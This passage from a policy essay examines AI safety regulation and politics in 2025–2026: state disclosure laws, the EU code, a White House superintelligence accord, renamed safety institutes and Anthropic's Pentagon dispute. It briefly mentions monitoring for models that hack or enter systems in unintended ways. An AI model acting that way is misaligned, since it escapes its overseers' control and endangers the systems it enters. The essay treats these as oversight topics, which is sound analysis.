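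The law can't have directly caused the earliest frameworks. A public deadline probably helped produce the next group, since several companies published close to it, but it didn't get Mistral or Zhipu to publish. European legislators had also been working on the AI Act since 2021, so some developers may have prepared for it, as deployers often do when they expect regulation.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish safety information when they release a model, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Stelling and colleagues note that each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though it is unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework. For Anthropic, which had $7 billion in annual revenue in 2025, a $1 million fine is about an hour and a quarter's revenue. Developers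 have more reason to worry about the publicity and about lawyers citing the violation in other cases against them.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, and California has passed laws setting up a process for validating AI auditors.

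The leading companies could satisfy much of these laws' duty to publish a framework with documents they already had, but most frontier developers would have to do something new to comply with a serious audit requirement. Anthropic had promised outside reviews about once a year, but only to check whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. G42 had promised annual outside audits of its compliance, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had said only that they might involve outside experts. Legislators in Illinois acted before most developers had volunteered to be audited.

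The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and regulators gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set standards and to report serious incidents.

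OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

Meta signed the White House promises in 2023 and the Seoul promises in 2024, neither of which carried penalties. It then refused to sign the code, the first of the three that a regulator could use in enforcing a law. Meta may have had a genuine legal objection, and its own framework got the fourth-highest grade, but its choices suggest that penalties mattered to it.

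Mistral, by contrast, had not published the framework it promised in Seoul but signed the European code, which obliges it to give one to the AI Office. Mistral sells mainly to European customers, who may want evidence that a supplier complies with European law. Its case suggests that a law can influence a company that ignored a voluntary promise, although the public can't check a framework that only a regulator has seen.

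### The 2026 accord compared with the 2023 promises

On 29 September 2026, between the second round of pauses and the midterm elections, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of these companies except xAI had also signed Biden's 2023 list. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed that list, did not take part in the accord.

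The accord is shorter and narrower than the 2023 promises. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider does the same check, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

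| Subject | 2023 promises | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Internal and external tests before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Dangers named | Biological and cyber risks, and wider effects on society | Biological, chemical and cyber risks, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| Outside checks | Independent experts carry out some tests; outsiders can report flaws | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether controls work |
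| Internal checks | None specified | A team checks the controls and makes sure problems are fixed |
| Board of directors | Not mentioned | An independent committee oversees the work |
| Sharing information | With other companies, governments, researchers and civil society | Companies meet regularly to set standards |
| Reports to the public | Abilities, limitations and suitable uses of models | Not mentioned |
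| Security of model weights | Protection against theft and insiders | Not mentioned |
| Labelling AI content | Watermarks or similar methods | Not mentioned |
| Bias and privacy | Research on both | Not mentioned |
| Using AI for social problems | Work on problems such as cancer and climate change | Not mentioned |
| Penalty for breaking the promise | None | None |

The accord improves on Biden's 2023 list in ways relevant to the summer's breaches. The 2023 promises concentrated on tests before release, but the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, which monitoring during training would cover. The accord also includes several measures that the frameworks lacked. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia had all scored zero for internal audit, and of the six companies only OpenAI had scored above 25% for a board committee that oversees risk.

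The accord does little to help the public check the companies' work. The auditor reports to a board committee, and nobody is required to publish the findings. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, to some extent, how it is tested. After scoring the 2023 promises, Wang and colleagues had recommended precise commitments whose results the public could verify.

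The agreement also dropped bias and privacy, which fits Republicans' dislike of Biden's approach. But it dropped watermarks and the protection of model weights too, which neither party has much reason to oppose, so politics can't explain all the omissions. The agreement was one page long and companies signed it soon after several breaches, so it was likely to focus on breaches.

The same companies signed for two very different presidents, which suggests that they wanted good relations with whoever was in office. Signing also required little of them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text says only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. A company that wanted stronger controls had reason to sign, as did one that hoped to avoid regulation, so what the companies do next will be better evidence of their motives than their signatures.

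The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this cooperation may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued, alleging that developers coordinated to "pace" AI development. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it against agreeing with competitors to slow down, even if it believes it can't safely do so alone.

By early December there was little evidence that the companies had carried out the accord. OpenAI had done the most in public, reaching agreements with four outside research organisations in November. Its board already had a safety committee before the company signed the accord, so its compliance with the fourth layer would not show that the accord had changed anything.

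On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether their models enter systems in unexpected ways, all by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

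These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 promises, which had none. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has named an auditor by the new year, but they won't know whether the auditor found anything wrong, or whether the company fixed it, unless the company publishes the results voluntarily or because a law requires it.

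## Whether political hostility changes safety practice or only its name

The administration that signed the accord had spent much of the previous year removing the word "safety" from the government's own AI work. If officials dislike only the word, organisations can drop it and carry on testing. If the hostility goes further, budgets and staff are likely to shrink, and organisations are likely to run fewer tests. An intermediate possibility is that the tests continue but the public never sees the results, or decision-makers ignore them.

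### The American institute loses a word

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind.

The institute nearly lost much of its staff before it was renamed. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was about to fire its probationary employees, who made up most of the institute because it was so new. By May the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The threat is weak evidence of hostility to AI safety in particular, because the administration was firing probationary employees across the government.

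In March 2025 NIST changed its terms for outside scientists who worked with the institute. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report, says the list of skills NIST wanted no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". The new terms asked scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". A scientist who tested whether models could help make a biological weapon could do the same work under either version. But NIST also removed the development of tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from, so the new terms changed some of the work as well as the wording.

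Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Five days earlier, Axios had expected the new name to keep the word "safety". MeriTalk quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he also told the centre to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The centre stayed inside NIST and became the industry's main government contact for testing.

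Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Lutnick's statement supports this account of the government's aims, but the centre kept testing models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, according to the Miami Herald, though that total doesn't separate those done under its old name. It had also made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, two people familiar with the centre said its research and testing had continued as before. It still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to work on alignment at OpenAI.

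The centre's budget didn't fall either. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024 and $10 million for the centre in 2026, and the centre could also spend about $5 million that year from a government technology loan. But developers released far more capable models over those two years, so a nearly flat budget probably bought less scrutiny of each one.

### Secrecy and White House control

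The centre's leadership, publications and influence suffered more than its tests did, and most of the damage came about a year after the renaming. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the head of NIST took over as acting director.

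In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The same month, Trump's order on AI security told the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, questioned two White House officials about the reported ban in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker. But that risk is a better reason to remove details from a report than to withhold every report.

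The centre also had little say when the government used its powers over frontier models. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested one of them a few days earlier, but Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. Nobody in government or at a frontier developer has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

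In autumn 2026 the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials then told the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It is too early to tell which will happen.

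Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. This is a drawback of the word "security", which otherwise seems to help AI proposals win support from both parties. If the results of the government's tests are classified, voters can't tell whether the tests are any good.

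Congress has shown more interest in protecting the centre, and not every Republican shares the White House's hostility. The House Science Committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise the centre's annual funding to $20 million.

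### The British institute kept more of its work

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

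But his department also said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". According to Fortune (2025), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had concentrated on security from the start. If he was right, the institute had done little work on bias, and the new name mostly ruled out work it might have done later. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was still "deeply concerned". AI Now, another research group, objected to the renamed institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory.

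By 2026 the British institute had more than three times the American centre's staff and six to eight times its budget, depending on whether the American figure includes the loan. The British institute's technology chief also advised the prime minister. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about their newest models that year listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the American centre.

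Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, so the word can't explain why the American centre did worse. A likelier reason is that British ministers wanted a strong institute and chose a name that suited their plans for it, while the White House mistrusted a body that Biden had created. But Trump's hostility did not cause the difference in budgets, because Britain was spending more long before either renaming. It gave the institute's forerunner £100 million in 2023.

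### Anthropic's two limits on military use

A government can rename its own institute, but it has to persuade or force a company to change its practices. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Two months later the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic's model, Claude, be available for "all lawful uses". In a court petition described by The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operate without human control.

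Dario Amodei defended the limit on weapons partly on engineering grounds, saying that today's models are not reliable enough to make such decisions. This didn't settle the dispute, because the Pentagon objected to a private supplier deciding how the military could use something it had bought. Presenting a practice as ordinary engineering is unlikely to help when the other side mainly cares who makes the decision.

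On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had mostly kept for foreign adversaries. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, he also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company.

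The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that Anthropic's public criticism was a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's decision. A Pentagon memo had raised its assessment of Anthropic's risk because of how the company dealt with the press. Days before applying the supply risk label, Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology, which makes little sense if he thought the technology was dangerous. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes Lin's conclusion that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

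On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. The judges said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

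Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the administration opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government.

The two rulings matter for any company that hopes to keep a contested practice by saying less about it. Lin's findings suggest that Anthropic might have escaped the worst penalties if it had kept its limits without publicizing the dispute. Under the Washington ruling, the limits alone were enough to justify the label. Both can be right. The Pentagon had demanded an end to the limits before the dispute became public, and it then punished Anthropic more severely than switching suppliers required.

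### How purchasing gives a label a price

Most companies can ignore a politician who calls them "woke", but not a customer as large as the Pentagon, especially one that also tells its suppliers what to buy. Suppose an engineering company does both civilian and defence work. Claude is worth $2 million a year to it and a rival model $1.8 million, so it buys Claude. The Pentagon then bans Claude from defence work. The company could keep using Claude for civilian projects, but it would have to run two AI systems and prove that it kept them apart. If that costs more than $200,000 a year, it will buy the rival model for all its work. Anthropic then loses the civilian business too, although the ban doesn't cover it.

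The business case for safety usually depends on customers who ask for it, for example by requesting audits, but the Pentagon gave Anthropic a commercial reason to drop its limits. A label also affects companies that misunderstand it or don't want to take chances. Hegseth originally told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, but the part of his instruction that survived in September bans its products only from their work for the Pentagon. A cautious contractor might still avoid the company until the case is over.

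The direct loss was small for Anthropic. Even the full $200 million would have been less than 3% of a year's revenue at the rate the company had reached in 2025. The indirect loss is much harder to estimate. Anthropic warned that the label could cost it billions in lost business and damage to its reputation, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. But it said this during a lawsuit, when it had good reason to stress the harm, and there seems to be no public figure for the sales it lost.

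The government also kept using Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military was still relying on it during the bombing of Iran. The Daily Signal cites a report that the National Security Agency was using the Mythos model. Officials wanted the technology even as they attacked the company, which may have limited the damage.

The effect on rivals' terms is also unclear. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after the ban. OpenAI says the agreement allows all lawful purposes but rules out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI on limits close to those it had refused from Anthropic. But the public has seen only parts of the contract, and a limit that depends on existing law may be weaker than one the supplier can enforce. Other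 developers may have decided not to ask for limits at all, and nobody outside those negotiations would know.

Anthropic kept its two limits, which is the best evidence in the dispute that a company will sometimes keep a safety practice despite political hostility and a real threat to its income. But Anthropic had plenty of other customers. A small company that earned most of its money from the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse.

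### Companies that keep the work and stop talking about it

A company can try to avoid such a fight by keeping a practice but no longer mentioning it. Many have done this with environmental programmes, which is known as "greenhushing". In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 large companies and found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based climate targets beyond the minimum. South Pole sells advice on such targets, but a company that wanted to look good would be unlikely to say in a survey that it was hiding its plans.

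Kim and Lyon's *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (2015) compares the cuts in greenhouse gases that American electric utilities reported voluntarily with their actual emissions. Some utilities exaggerated their cuts, while others claimed less than they had achieved. The researchers could detect this understatement because other records showed what the utilities had emitted. There is no similar public record of the tests AI companies run on their models, so a researcher couldn't distinguish a company that tests quietly from one that has stopped.

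Diversity programmes show why it matters whether a company changes its practice or only the name. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make federal contractors certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes, and a false certificate could expose a contractor to heavy damages. Many large American companies then removed or softened references to diversity in their annual reports. Some kept the same programmes under names such as "inclusion" or "belonging", while others closed them, so the change in wording alone doesn't show which a company did. A new name gave companies only limited protection, because the order also covered their conduct.

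An AI company that stops discussing its safety tests publicly may protect them from political attack, but customers can't compare it with its competitors, and other companies can't copy its methods. Researchers who score companies on public documents, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House promises, would have to give it a zero. Silence also makes a practice easier to abandon. If a company has never told anyone that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, its finance director can cancel the tests without explaining the decision to customers or reporters.

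Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 can limit this silence, because they apply no matter what the companies or the president call the subject.

### Separating the label from the policy

These cases are hard to judge mainly because governments usually change the name and the policy at about the same time. The British institute's new name came with a decision not to focus on bias. The NIST terms dropped the phrase "AI fairness" together with work on labelling AI-generated content. In both cases, the new governments dropped tasks they did not want, while tests for cyber and biological dangers continued. This suggests that policy aims mattered more than vocabulary. If the word "safety" had been the main problem, tests for biological weapons should have suffered as well, since frontier developers use that word for them.

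Trump's order of 29 September 2026 comes closest to changing only the label. It told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order gave the new term the same legal definition as the old one, at least until officials could propose another. Researchers could compare what agencies spent on testing before and after the order. But Trump announced the accord on the same day and a new task force within a week, so either might explain a change in spending. The new name is also flattering, so the comparison would show little about the effect of a hostile one.

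To tell whether political hostility changed the two institutes' work or only their names, researchers would need yearly figures for staff and spending on each type of risk, and a list of the tests each institute started, finished and published. If the American centre ran as many biological tests in 2026 as in 2024 but published none, it became less open. If it also ran fewer tests while the government still called biological weapons a priority, hostility to the institute itself would be a more plausible cause. Internal messages from June 2026 could show whether officials stopped publication to protect secrets, to spare companies embarrassment, or for some other reason.

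Researchers could compare how Anthropic's sales changed after 27 February 2026 among companies that had Pentagon contracts and among similar companies that had none. If sales fell only among contractors, the purchasing ban was probably responsible. A fall among Republican-led companies with no defence work would suggest that the political label had its own effect. Anthropic has most of the sales figures needed, but it would have little reason to publish them while the case is in court.
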